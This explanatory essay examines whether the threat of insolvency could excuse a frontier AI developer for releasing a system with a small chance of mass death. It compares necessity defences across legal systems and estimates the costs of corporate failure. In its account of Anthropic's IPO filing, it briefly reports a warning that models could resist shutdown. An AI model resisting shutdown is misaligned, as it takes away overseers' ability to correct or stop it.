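# Can the threat of insolvency excuse a firm for exposing the public to a risk of mass death?

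## The plea of insolvency and what it has to show

In law and moral philosophy, necessity is the plea that a normally wrongful act was the only way to avoid a harm serious enough to outweigh it. Someone who smashes a car window to free a child from the heat can make this plea, and few people would object. Company managers sometimes make it too, saying they had to do something dangerous, such as running a plant with a faulty valve or selling a product before finishing the tests, because the company would otherwise have gone bankrupt.

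When a firm goes bankrupt, investors lose savings, employees lose jobs, and a working organisation may break up. The question is whether this damage is large enough, and of the right kind, to weigh against a chance of killing a very large number of people. Few companies have ever faced this question on that scale. The developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day) may face it, and one has told prospective investors both that its technology could endanger humanity and that it could run short of money.

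### Four things to prove

Suppose a wildfire is moving towards a town, and a farmer burns her neighbour's wheat to make a firebreak. If the neighbour sues her, the farmer has to show four things.

1. The danger was real. The fire was heading for the town and would soon have reached it.
2. She had no reasonable alternative. No fire crew could come in time, and no bare ground lay in the fire's path.
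3. She was not at fault for the danger. She had not started the fire herself by burning rubbish on a dry day.
4. The balance of harms favoured what she did. A field of wheat matters much less than a town.

She needs all of them. If a fire crew was waiting round the corner, her plea fails however small the field. These are the usual requirements, though legal codes word them differently and some are more forgiving about fault. Lawyers call the comparison of the field with the town the "balance-of-harms requirement", or "proportionality".

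For a company in the farmer's place, the danger is insolvency. Its alternatives might include borrowing, selling new shares, cutting spending or accepting a takeover, and if any of these is open to it, it has no plea. It will also find it hard to show that it was not at fault if it chose to sign the contracts now straining its finances. The subject here is the balance of harms, and the other conditions come in only as further hurdles. The balance is worth considering separately because, if a company's failure cannot outweigh a risk of mass death even when the company is blameless and has no alternative, nobody needs to examine its accounts to check those conditions. The company must still meet them if its failure can outweigh the risk.

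The farmer destroys the wheat for certain, whereas the company exposes others to a chance of harm, which is called risk imposition. Most likely nobody will be hurt, which helps the company's case. But the farmer acts to save other people and can pay for the wheat afterwards, while the company acts largely to save itself.

Philosophers and lawyers distinguish justifications from excuses. Someone who offers a justification claims that the act was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances, while someone who offers an excuse concedes that the act was wrong but denies deserving blame for it. The farmer has a justification, while a bank clerk who opens the vault with a gun at his head may have only an excuse. Everyday English uses "excuse" for both, so a company in trouble might mean either that releasing its product was the right decision or that anyone under the same pressure would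 have released it. The balance of harms matters most to the first claim, since an act that risks far more harm than it prevents is hard to call right. It also matters to the second, because we sympathise less with people under pressure the more harm they are ready to do to others. A board of directors that deliberates for weeks with its lawyers also has a weak case for comparing itself to the clerk.

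### What "going under" can mean

A firm is insolvent if it cannot pay its debts when they fall due or if its debts exceed its assets. It can meet one description without the other. A property firm with valuable buildings may be unable to pay wages on Friday, while a firm with plenty of cash this year may owe more than it owns.

Insolvency can lead to several outcomes. In a reorganisation, a court stops creditors from collecting while the company renegotiates its debts. The creditors often end up owning the company and the old shareholders often end up with nothing, but the business carries on. American Airlines, for example, kept flying throughout its bankruptcy of 2011 to 2013. In a sale, another company buys the business as a going concern, perhaps with most of its staff. In a liquidation, the company stops trading and a trustee sells its assets to pay the creditors. Dissolution ends the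 company's existence as a legal person. Here, corporate death means the dissolution of a company both as a legal person and as an organisation, as distinct from an insolvency that it survives. Solvent companies can also dissolve if their owners vote for it.

Default comes earlier than any of these. A borrower defaults when it misses a payment or breaks some other term of a loan, and the lender may then demand immediate repayment or agree to wait. So a manager who says "we will go under" could mean anything from a difficult negotiation with the bank to the end of the organisation. The plea is much weaker at the mild end of that range, where a company's warnings to its investors usually begin.

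### Where the plea arises in AI

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must lodge with the US securities regulator before it offers shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the list of risks takes up nearly a third of the 335-page filing. In it, Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", where an existential risk is one of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. It adds that its models could resist shutdown and that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. If neither Anthropic nor its insurers could pay for the harm, the victims would go uncompensated.

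The filing also warns of financial risk. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), while many of its customers can cut their use at short notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, quotes the company on the consequence: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". NDTV Profit paraphrases a further warning that slower growth than Anthropic expects could strain its liquidity (the cash available to pay bills) and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements.

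Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that investors cannot complain later that they weren't told, so neither warning should be read as a forecast. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that a sprawling list is common. The reported passages give no probability for a catastrophe or a default, and they contain no statement that Anthropic would accept a higher risk of one to avoid the other.

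Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic concedes in a leaked draft that it must divide limited funds between computing power, talent and safety. According to *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026), its updated prospectus includes a warning that competitors could gain an edge by developing models faster. The nearest thing to a plea of insolvency concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their own successors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the filing as claiming that the business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this. CBS News reports that the filing also lists the technique as a hazard, because new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them. On thezvi's reading, the company treats a dangerous step as a condition of commercial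 success. But losing to a rival falls short of insolvency, and the reading is a commentator's summary of a long document.

No frontier developer appears to have explicitly pleaded insolvency. Critics attribute the plea to the companies, or a reader can assemble it from their separate statements about danger, money and competition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has disclaimed it. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote on the day the shares began trading, in a message that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reproduces. He also promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Shares Soar 34% On Market Debut, Valuation Hits $2 Trillion*, he said the aim was to improve the whole industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning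 or losing at any given time". These commitments are clear, but he made them just after a record IPO, and a company would plead insolvency when it was short of money.

Anthropic's insolvency looks distant for now. Its share offering, priced at $83 a share, raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale to business partners raised another $26 billion. Trading began on 19 November. The price fell below $83 within a week, but by 3 December it had reached a record $122.18, which valued the company at roughly $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Even before the offering, Anthropic held more cash and short-term investments than its commitments for the following twelve months, on The Tech Portal's figures. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that the company is in good shape today but could later struggle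 to honour its commitments if demand for its products levels off.

One recent delay was a small test of whether caution ruins a firm. On 30 November Anthropic said it would put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks to meet safety goals. Its shares rose almost 16% that day. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German page for investors, lists other possible causes, including the stock's entry into global MSCI indices and rumours of strong November revenue. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors reward delay, though it is slightly better evidence that a short delay need not frighten them.

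### Closing down, and the fear of lawsuits

Some critics argue from AI developers' own warnings that one frontier company, no matter which, should shut down. It should announce that powerful AI could end the human race, that it does not know how to make the technology safe, and that it refuses to be the one that builds it. These critics doubt that one closure would lead to a general halt, but they hope it would persuade governments and rival companies that the danger is serious. Sceptics reply that much of the public would see a loss-making business presenting its own collapse as a decision made on principle.

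In one variant, the company stays open and spends its entire budget on safety research and coordination between developers until the money runs out. Anyone who finds this reasonable has already decided that the company's survival matters less than the danger.

An obvious objection to closing an AI company is that its investors would sue. The critics' main answer is that fear of a lawsuit is about the worst reason anyone could give for risking everybody's life. They also believe that Anthropic could lawfully close itself because it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors have duties beyond profit. They are less sure about OpenAI.

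The legal half has some support. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct materially affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law also protects directors who strike that balance if they are well informed, have no personal stake, and reach a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. But directors must still consider the stockholders' money, and no court seems to have decided whether they may give it so little weight that they close a trillion-dollar company.

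The moral half of the critics' argument is hard to fault, but it addresses only an easier case, the threat of a lawsuit by investors. A successful lawsuit moves money from a company or its directors to its investors. Insolvency can also harm employees, lenders, suppliers and customers, most of whom had no say in the company's plans. A company that pleads insolvency therefore points to a larger loss than the one the critics dismiss, and its plea needs a separate answer.

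### The example firm

The running example is a simplified firm, because real companies bring too many complications at once. The firm is worth $2 trillion, has 5,000 staff, and faces liquidation unless it releases a new AI system that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing mass death. Its size is realistic. Anthropic's market value was around $2 trillion at its opening price, counting employees' stock options and restricted shares, and thezvi gives its headcount as about 5,300. The probability is invented and is not an estimate for any actual system.

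The case has two versions, both with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. In the first, the disaster would kill a million people. Multiplying that number by the probability gives 100 expected deaths. In the second, the disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, which gives 800,000 expected deaths. The firm employs 5,000 people, so there are 50 jobs for every expected death in the first version and 160 expected deaths for every job in the second.

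The number of expected deaths is an average and does not match any actual outcome. In both versions, there is a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that the release kills nobody. If ten thousand such firms each took the million-person gamble once, there would be one disaster on average, with a million dead, or 100 per firm. The same reasoning does not apply when 8 billion lives are at risk, because the first disaster would leave nobody to take the remaining gambles. It is therefore open to dispute whether 800,000 expected deaths is the right number to weigh.

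Nearly every other detail favours the firm. It faces liquidation, whereas a real company might hope to be reorganised or bought. The release is certain to save it, nothing else can, and the firm did nothing to cause the crisis. The main way a real company could strengthen this plea is by adding a claim about other people's safety, for instance that less careful rivals would take its place.

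## The legal test of the lesser harm and the interests it counts

A criminal court tests the balance of harms in two steps. It first decides whether the interest the defendant was trying to protect is of a kind that counts. Some countries let a defendant plead a threat to anything of value, including money, while others accept only a threat to somebody's life, body or freedom. If the interest counts, the court then weighs it against the harm the defendant caused or risked.

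Suppose a baker's freezers fail at night and he runs a red light to save his stock. If the law counts property, a court will weigh the stock against the danger at the junction. If it counts only bodily harm, his defence fails however much the stock was worth. The difference matters to a company pleading insolvency, because a larger company or a smaller danger might change the outcome only where the law counts financial loss.

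### Justifications

The most generous wording is in the US Model Penal Code, a model statute published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Many states have borrowed from it. Section 3.02 justifies conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid an evil to himself or somebody else, if that evil is greater than the one the broken law is meant to prevent. According to Carolina Academic Press' *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), the evil need not be physical, so a defendant could plead economic harm. Morawetz, in *Justification*, likewise counts threats to property. The Code also defines "person" to include a corporation where relevant. A failing company can therefore meet the first requirement, that there be an evil to avoid, and it can plead the losses of its investors and staff as well as its own.

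The judge or jury then compares the harms, regardless of how the defendant weighed them. Morawetz distinguishes mistakes of fact from mistakes of value. A passer-by who tackles an actor rehearsing the stabbing in *Julius Caesar* can still plead necessity if the mistake was reasonable, but a ship's captain who saves a cargo of valuable paintings and lets the passengers drown cannot, even if he sincerely believes the art matters more. A court might therefore forgive a company's directors for a reasonable error about how dangerous their product was, but not for thinking the company worth more than other people's lives.

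The captain is an easy case because he sacrifices objects to prevent certain deaths. Critics of the Code doubt that judges have an agreed way to weigh harms in more difficult cases. Morawetz reports that some critics object that evils have no natural unit of measurement. Others object that nobody knows which harms to count. When a starving man steals bread, a court could weigh his hunger against the baker's loss alone, or it could also count the damage to respect for the law if every hungry person were allowed to steal. Counting the wider damage weakens a failing company's case, because if one firm may endanger the public to stay solvent, so may every other firm in the same position.

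New York's version is stricter. The case for avoiding the injury must "clearly" outweigh the case for obeying the law, by ordinary standards of intelligence and morality. Morawetz takes this to rule out close cases.

Section 34 of the German Criminal Code also protects property, but requires the protected interest to outweigh the other by an even wider margin. As translated in the University of Nottingham's *Necessity*, it covers danger to "life, limb, freedom, honour, property or another legal interest", and the protected interest must "substantially" outweigh the other. According to Hefendehl (2023), *Der rechtfertigende Notstand und verwandte Fälle*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Freiburg, German lawyers rank personal interests such as health and freedom above property, and almost always rank life and limb highest.

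Property can still outweigh a personal interest in German law if the threatened loss is very large and the person barely suffers. On Hefendehl's account, someone could justifiably lock another person up for a few minutes, with no lasting effects, to prevent very great damage to property. This is about the most helpful point in German doctrine for a $2 trillion company, but death is a far graver harm than a few minutes' confinement.

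German courts also consider whose interests the defendant sacrificed. A defendant who solves his problem at the expense of a bystander needs a stronger case than one who acts against the source of the danger. Hefendehl describes a 1979 case in which a man kept breaking into a couple's home at night, until the husband shot him in the buttock as he fled. The husband could rely on necessity partly because the intruder had brought the conflict on himself. Members of the public have usually done nothing to make an AI company insolvent, so a company that endangers them to stay solvent would need the stronger case.

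The company might argue that its survival matters to the whole economy. Most German lawyers accept that public interests can count under section 34. A minority would limit the section to individuals' interests, because they fear that anyone could otherwise break the law in the name of the public good. Even under the majority view, this argument rarely succeeds, because a person who sees a public interest in danger can usually call on the state.

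France and Italy set different limits on the defence. Article 122-7 of the French code protects a person who faces a present or imminent danger to himself, to someone else or to property, and who does what is necessary to save them. He loses the defence if the means he used were out of proportion to the gravity of the threat. This test is looser than the German one, because the harm he avoided need not be greater than the harm he did, so long as the two are not badly mismatched.

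Article 54 of the Italian code applies only when there is a present danger of serious harm to a person, and the act must be proportionate to that danger. A company's liquidation is not such a danger. The company could point out that unemployment damages people's health, but an illness that may follow months after a dismissal is hard to describe as a present danger.

### Excuses

German law puts the two pleas in neighbouring sections. Gesetze im Internet, the German government's online collection of federal statutes, translates their titles as "Necessity as justification" (section 34) and "Necessity as defence" (section 35). Section 35, the excuse, applies when someone breaks the law to avert a present danger to life, limb or liberty from himself, a relative or another person close to him. It does not cover dangers to property or to strangers.

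Under section 35, however, the defendant need not show that he saved more than he destroyed. Berger (2002), in *A Choice Among Values*, recalls Immanuel Kant's example of a drowning man who pushes another off a plank that can hold only one of them. Kant thought the man blameworthy but exempt from punishment. Taking one life to save another is no net gain, so the man's act is not justified, but section 35 could excuse him. The section does not excuse someone who ought to have put up with the danger, for instance because he caused it.

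An excuse can cover a wider range of threats. Article 18 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937), as published by droit-bilingue.ch, covers threats to property and "other interests of high value". If the defendant could reasonably have given up the endangered interest, he gets a lighter sentence, and if he could not, he commits no offence. A company facing liquidation would have an interest of a kind the article covers, but it would still have to explain why it could not reasonably accept liquidation, as thousands of insolvent companies do every year.

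Canadian judges call necessity an excuse but still compare the harms. In *Perka* (1984), the crew of a ship carrying cannabis had put into a cove in British Columbia after running into trouble at sea. PastPaperHero's student summary, *Perka v. The Queen*, lists the Supreme Court's three requirements as clear and imminent peril, no reasonable legal alternative, and proportionality. According to Alexi's *the common law defence of necessity*, the harm inflicted had to be less than the harm avoided. In *Latimer* (2001), the court applied a less strict test, requiring the harm avoided to be comparable to the harm inflicted or clearly greater. Equal harms can meet that test, though they would not meet the Model Penal Code's.

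Robert Latimer, a Saskatchewan farmer, killed his 12-year-old daughter, Tracy, who had severe cerebral palsy and seemed to be in great pain. The Supreme Court of Canada described the defence of necessity as "narrow and of limited application" and agreed with the trial judge that the jury should not consider it. Tracy was not terminally ill, and a feeding tube might have allowed more effective pain relief. The court found it hard to imagine a killing that would meet the proportionality requirement, but it left the question open. *Necessity and Death*, an article in the *Alberta Law Review*, argues that an intentional killing is never proportionate. It describes the Canadian defence as a blend of excuse and justification. That seems right, because a pure excuse would hardly need to compare the harm done with the harm avoided.

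Article 31(1)(d) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, covers threats of imminent death or serious bodily harm, whether they come from other people or from circumstances beyond the defendant's control. The defendant must act reasonably and must not *intend* to cause a greater harm than the one he is trying to avoid. No AI company is likely to test the article, because the court tries only human beings, and only for crimes such as genocide and war crimes. But like section 35, the article combines a short list of threats with a lenient balancing of harms.

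### Why fear matters, and whose fear

A defendant who claims a justification usually has to show that the act prevented more harm than it caused. The kind of harm matters less, because saving a warehouse is also a benefit. An excuse requires only that most people would have given way to the same pressure, and they might have done so even if it did more harm than good.

That makes the pressure all-important. Few of us could promise to behave well while drowning, but we expect people to bear the loss of money without endangering others, because most people manage it. Morawetz describes the test for duress (the excuse for people who act under threats) in terms of a person of reasonable firmness, and notes that duress, unlike necessity, does not cover threats to property.

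In a judgment on duress, the Supreme Court of Canada limited the excuse to people who act in a "morally involuntary manner", with realistically no choice. Berger objects that such people do choose. A hungry thief may remember that theft is illegal and decide that feeding her family matters more. Berger concludes that necessity should be a justification. On his reasoning, a board that deliberates before a release has also chosen.

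The company itself is even less likely to qualify under section 35. Only human beings have life and limb, and "life" cannot reasonably be stretched to cover an entry in the commercial register. A company also cannot lose its nerve under pressure. German criminal courts do not convict companies in any case, although regulators can fine them, so section 35 concerns only individuals.

Managers may fear losing their salaries, shares and reputations, and may dread telling 5,000 people that they are out of work. But none of this endangers anyone's life, limb or liberty, and most of the staff are not close to the directors in the sense that section 35 requires.

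Deterrence is another reason not to excuse managers. Berger quotes Thomas Macaulay, who drafted a penal code for India in the nineteenth century. Macaulay accepted that the threat of punishment cannot stop a man who faces something worse, such as immediate death, but he thought it could still discourage people from getting into such situations. Prison is worse than losing a job, so the threat of it can deter managers on the day of the release. It can also deter them years earlier, when they decide how much to borrow. A fine means little to a firm on the brink of liquidation, so the company is harder to deter, but that is a reason to prosecute its managers rather than excuse anyone.

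Excuses are also personal. Morawetz points out that someone who helps with a justified act commits no crime, while someone who helps a person acting under duress may be guilty unless he was under duress too. Releasing a frontier AI system takes many engineers, executives and suppliers. If the release was excusable but not justified, each of them would need to have acted out of fear themselves to be excused.

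### The employee who fears dismissal

The most sympathetic defendant is an employee whose boss tells him to do something dangerous or lose his job, and German lawyers have argued about such cases for decades. Linke's article on the crime of water pollution, *Die Gewässerverunreinigung nach § 324 StGB*, considers an employee who faces dismissal if he refuses an order that would harm the environment. In a 1978 case, the Higher Regional Court of Oldenburg held that a threatened dismissal resembles a necessity and could in principle justify an offence. It reasoned that a secure job is a protected interest in its own right and can be worth more than somebody's property.

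Under the prevailing view, the defence fails, and Linke agrees. The employee would have to show that his job substantially outweighed the damage to the environment, and Linke, citing a 1999 decision of Bavaria's highest court, can hardly imagine such a case. German employment law also protects workers against dismissal, so a court can expect them to refuse an illegal order. Schall, a commentator whom Linke cites, thinks section 35 doesn't excuse the employee either, because there is no emergency of the kind it requires. Linke expects section 34 to justify water pollution only in catastrophes, for example when somebody pours chemicals into a river to bind spilled oil.

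Much of the disagreement over section 34 is about how much the competing interests weigh. The main objection to the employee's plea is that his job does not outweigh the damage, and one can make that objection while accepting that a job is an interest that counts. Under section 35 a job is the wrong kind of interest, because losing it is not a danger to life, limb or liberty.

A failing company would gain little even if the Oldenburg court was right, because the court ranked a job above property, not above a life. The company can reply that it has 5,000 jobs to save, but philosophers disagree about whether many smaller losses can add up to outweigh a death.

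### A death and a chance of a death

Most of these cases involve people who did some definite harm, whereas the example firm would probably kill nobody. In ordinary life, people who only create a risk often don't need a plea of necessity. Every delivery van slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die, but its driver commits no crime if he drives carefully. Necessity becomes relevant only when a risk is already wrongful, because it is too large for its purpose or breaks a safety rule.

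In American law, part of the comparison of harms is included in the definition of the offence. The Model Penal Code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk. If prosecutors charged the example firm with recklessly endangering the public, the firm would first deny that the risk was unjustifiable, and to do so it would compare the same harms as in the lesser-harm test.

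American courts also treat a risk more leniently than a deliberate killing. Cohan (2006), in *Homicide by Necessity*, finds that courts have consistently refused the necessity defence for intentional homicide, and that Missouri and Kentucky exclude it by statute. The Model Penal Code departs from this practice, because its drafters wanted the defence to remain open to someone who kills one person to save several. A company that releases a risky product does not intend to kill, so the more lenient cases on risk are the relevant ones.

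Cohan's example is *People v. Maher*, a New York case of 1992. Maher had a minor traffic accident, and the other driver became aggressive and reached into the back of his own car. Maher thought he was reaching for a weapon, sped away and killed a pedestrian. New York's highest court held that the jury should have considered whether necessity justified the speeding. But Maher feared for his own safety, and a driver who sped to the bank to save his business would have had a much harder time claiming necessity.

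Judges assess a risk as it reasonably looked at the moment of decision. Morawetz gives the example of castaways who kill and eat one of their number shortly before a ship unexpectedly finds them. The killing turns out to have been unnecessary, but that does not defeat their plea if they had reasonably expected no rescue. Likewise, neither a disaster nor a lucky escape would by itself decide a company's plea. Under the Code, however, a defendant who was reckless or negligent in judging the act necessary loses the defence against charges of recklessness or negligence, which are the charges prosecutors would be most likely to bring against a company.

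German law is the most explicit about probability, because a court applying section 34 must consider the degree of danger on each side. Under the prevailing rule, nobody may weigh life against life. In Hefendehl's example, a signalman who sees a runaway train heading for a full passenger train is not justified in diverting it onto a siding, where it kills one worker. But exposing others to a small risk can be justified. A rescuer may break the speed limit to help a badly injured passenger, because the passenger is in much greater danger than other road users. More generally, Hefendehl writes, a person who averts a certain harm by slightly endangering something else is usually protecting the stronger interest.

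The example firm fits that last description quite well, since its liquidation is certain and the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. But the rescuer has a life at stake on both sides, while the firm has money on one side and a million or more lives on the other. A real company's insolvency would also be only a forecast, so a judge who multiplies the deaths by their probability should do the same with the bankruptcy.

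German law can also punish the exposure itself. Linke notes that an intentional polluter commits a more serious crime if he puts one person in danger of death or endangers the health of a large number of people. Most commentators think 20 people are enough, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted 14 under a similar provision on arson. But the danger must be concrete, and a chance of 1 in 10,000 may be too remote.

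The other codes leave more to the judge. French courts compare the means used with the gravity of the threat, and Italian courts compare the act with the danger. Neither article mentions probability, though a judge could treat a remote risk as less serious than a killing. The Canadian formula compares the harm inflicted with the harm avoided, so it is unclear how to count harm that may never happen. Section 35 requires no comparison that a low probability could affect, and the Swiss excuse depends on what the defendant could reasonably give up. Under both, a small risk to others presumably makes it easier to excuse a person whose own danger qualifies. Under the Rome Statute, the defendant must not intend to cause a greater harm, so someone who only risks causing one seems to pass that part of the test.

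A necessity defense can wrongly allow a small risk of mass death if it rules out disproportionate harm only when that harm is intended or likely. In 1878 the jurist James Fitzjames Stephen proposed such a clause for English law, which Berger reprints. It required that the evil inflicted be "neither intended nor likely to be disproportionate" to the evil avoided. A disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance is not likely, so on a literal reading the example firm would satisfy this requirement however many people it might kill. The commissioners who reviewed the draft dropped the clause for other reasons.

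Since *R v Howe* (1987), duress has not been a defence to murder in English law. Tamblyn (2015), in *Necessity and Murder*, suggests that this is because the killer transfers a risk of death from himself to somebody else. The example firm's conduct is harder to defend, because it avoids a risk of losing money by exposing other people to a risk of death. Tamblyn would allow a killing when everyone in a group is about to die from the same cause and killing one particular person is the only way to save any of the others. The firm's investors and the public are not in that position, because the public would survive the firm's liquidation.

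### The example firm under each test

| Test | Threats that count | Required balance | Result for the example firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code, section 3.02 | Any evil, including economic harm | Harm avoided must be greater | Passes on kind; size depends on how the court treats a small chance of death |
| New York Penal Law | Public or private injury | Must clearly outweigh | Passes on kind; fails on size if the comparison is close |
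| German code, section 34 | Any legal interest, including property | Must substantially outweigh | Passes on kind; very probably fails on size |
| French code, article 122-7 | Danger to people or property | Means must not be disproportionate | Passes on kind; probably fails on size |
| Italian code, article 54 | Serious harm to a person | Act must be proportionate to the danger | Fails on kind |
| German code, section 35 | Life, limb or liberty of oneself or someone close | No comparison, but a person must bear some dangers | Fails on kind |
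| Swiss code, article 18 | Life, limb, freedom, honour, property and other valuable interests | Whether the person could reasonably give up the interest | Passes on kind; a lighter sentence at best |
| Canadian rule in *Perka* and *Latimer* | Imminent peril, with no fixed list | Harm avoided must be comparable or clearly greater | Probably fails on size |
| Rome Statute, article 31(1)(d) | Death or serious bodily harm | No intention to cause a greater harm | Fails on kind |

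The verdicts on size are predictions, since no court seems to have decided a case like this one. They are least certain in the version with a million potential victims, where the firm can weigh $2 trillion and 5,000 jobs against 100 expected deaths. A judge who accepts that way of counting might find for the firm under the Model Penal Code or even in France, but one who thinks of the captain and his paintings will not.

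The firm's case is much worse in the version with 8 billion potential victims. Criminal courts usually hear a plea of necessity after the harm, but here nobody would survive to hold a trial. Prosecutors would therefore have to charge the firm before the harm occurred, and they could only charge it with endangering people.

Even if a firm could show that its insolvency would be the greater harm, it would face another objection. American and German courts refuse the necessity plea where the legislature has already settled the conflict. Hefendehl gives the example of a patient who handles illegal drugs to relieve pain and cannot plead necessity because the law already provides a permit procedure. Bankruptcy law is a settlement of this kind. It determines who bears the loss when a company cannot pay its debts, broadly the shareholders first and then the creditors in order of priority. A company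 that releases a dangerous product to avoid insolvency moves part of that burden onto the public. Hefendehl allows an exception for dangers so extraordinary that the legislature did not take them into account. But legislators wrote bankruptcy law precisely for companies that cannot pay their debts, even if the failure of a $2 trillion company might be larger than any of them imagined.

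## What is lost when a firm fails, and who loses it

Bankruptcy law determines who bears the losses when a company fails, but not how large they are. If one of two pizzerias on a street closes, and each was worth $200,000 to its owner, the owner of the closed one is $200,000 poorer. But most of his customers start eating at the other pizzeria, a café buys his oven, and his cook finds a new job after six weeks. The net loss to everyone on the street might be $40,000: six weeks of the cook's work, some fittings that nobody could reuse, and the extra enjoyment a few regulars got from his better crust.

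The owner's $200,000 is a private loss, the amount particular people lose. The $40,000 is the social loss, the net amount everyone loses together. A company in trouble will naturally quote the private figure, because it is usually larger. But if the company claims to be endangering the public for the sake of the economy, it needs to use the social figure, because its rivals' extra profits are part of the economy too.

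### Shareholders and lenders

A company's share price reflects the profits that investors expect, and some of those profits may come from taking customers from rivals. If the company fails, the rivals keep those customers. The company's code, patents and buildings also keep some of their value under a new owner.

Share prices also move with investors' opinions. According to Hindustan Times, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and about $965 billion in May. If its value fell from $2 trillion, where it opened in November, back to $380 billion, shareholders would lose about $1.6 trillion on paper. That would hurt anyone who had bought in November, but the world would still have the same data centres, engineers and software.

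Lenders usually recover part of their money. They also charge risky borrowers more interest, so they have already collected something for the risk. Much of what they fail to recover was wasted long before the default, when the borrower spent it on an unprofitable project.

Default itself can also destroy value. Customers leave, managers spend their time with lawyers, and a trustee sells equipment in a hurry. *A Market-Based Study of the Cost of Default* (Davydenko, Strebulaev and Zhao, 2011) estimated this loss for 175 companies that defaulted between 1997 and 2010. The loss is hard to measure because a defaulting company is usually in trouble already, and investors have marked down its shares and bonds in anticipation of the default.

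Their method works backwards from market prices. Suppose a company would be worth $100 million if it paid its debts and $70 million if it defaulted, and investors put the chance of default at 40%. Its shares and debt together then sell for $88 million, which is 60% of $100 million plus 40% of $70 million. When it defaults, the price drops by $18 million. The true cost of default is $30 million, but investors had already allowed for 40% of it. In general:

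fall in price = cost of default × (1 − the probability of default that investors expected)

A researcher who observes the fall and estimates the probability can solve for the cost.

On average, default cost 21.7% of the market value of a company's assets. The cost was 14.7% when a company renegotiated with its bondholders and 30.5% when it went bankrupt. In 30% of the defaults the company's value rose, perhaps because the default forced a sale or a change of direction that managers had resisted.

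At 30.5%, bankruptcy would cost the example firm's investors $610 billion. That is enormous, but less than a third of the $2 trillion the firm would probably quote. It is also a private loss. For example, when passengers leave a bankrupt airline for its competitors, the competitors' investors gain money that the airline's investors lose. But liquidation probably destroys more than an average bankruptcy, and the $610 billion leaves out the losses of employees and customers.

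### Employees' pay

*Employee Costs of Corporate Bankruptcy* (Graham, Kim and colleagues, 2022) followed about 234,000 people who worked for 130 listed American companies a year before those companies filed for bankruptcy. It compared their earnings with those of workers at similar companies that had not filed, allowing for differences between industries, counties and years. A year after the bankruptcy, the affected workers were earning 13% less than before, even counting unemployment benefits. From the year of the bankruptcy to six years afterwards, they lost the equivalent of 87% of one year's pay.

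The average includes many people who kept their jobs, so it is probably too low for a liquidation, where everyone loses their job. Losses were larger among people who left their industry and in places with few similar employers. They were about three times as large in a separate sample of 235 private companies.

Suppose the example firm pays its staff $500,000 a year on average. If each of the 5,000 loses 87% of a year's pay, the total is about $2.2 billion, roughly a thousandth of the firm's market value. Tripling it makes little difference. The employees attract most of the sympathy when a company fails, but nearly all the money in this account belongs to investors. (Some of the investors are employees, of course, and a member of staff with most of her savings in the firm's shares would lose twice.)

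Workers also receive some compensation in advance, because companies with shakier finances have to pay more to attract them. Graham and colleagues estimate that this extra pay costs a typical company with a BBB credit rating about 3% of its value. But someone who joined years earlier, when the company looked safe, may not have received it.

### Deaths after layoffs

Losing a job can also shorten a person's life. This harm matters more than its dollar value suggests, because it means that both the firm's failure and the risk it imposes on the public can lead to deaths.

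The best-known evidence comes from *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009), which studied men in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same employer from 1974 to 1979. The study counted a man as displaced if he left that employer between 1980 and 1986 and its workforce had shrunk by at least 30% from its peak. It used federal death records up to 2006 to compare the mortality of displaced men with that of similar men who had not been displaced.

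In the year after losing their jobs, the displaced men died at a rate 50–100% higher than expected. If a man's risk of dying that year would otherwise have been 4 in 1,000, it rose to between 6 and 8 in 1,000. The effect shrank with time, but after 20 years the death rate was still 10–15% higher than expected. A man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier if the increase lasted for the rest of his life. Men close to retirement suffered little effect.

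Companies may lay off their sickest workers first, so Sullivan and von Wachter also compared whole workforces, including the men who stayed, and found a similar pattern. They concede that their figures may overstate the usual effect because Pennsylvania's recession was severe. They also found that mortality rose more among workers who lost more of their earnings.

Later research broadly supports the link, but the effect differs greatly between groups. *In Sickness and in Health* (Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,100 additional deaths for every 100,000 men who lose their jobs, 40% of them among the men's spouses. It found no such effect when women lost their jobs. *Layoff experience in adulthood and all-cause mortality among US adults, 1979-2022* (Yu, Kezios and colleagues, 2025) found about 19 excess deaths per 10,000 person-years among people with one layoff, with a margin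 of error from 1 to 36. This is only an association, so poor health may explain some of the layoffs. Earlier European studies disagreed. Sullivan and von Wachter cite one that found excess deaths in Sweden for up to four years and another that found none in Finland. More recent Finnish data, on almost 600,000 workers, do show a rise of about 9% in the risk of death.

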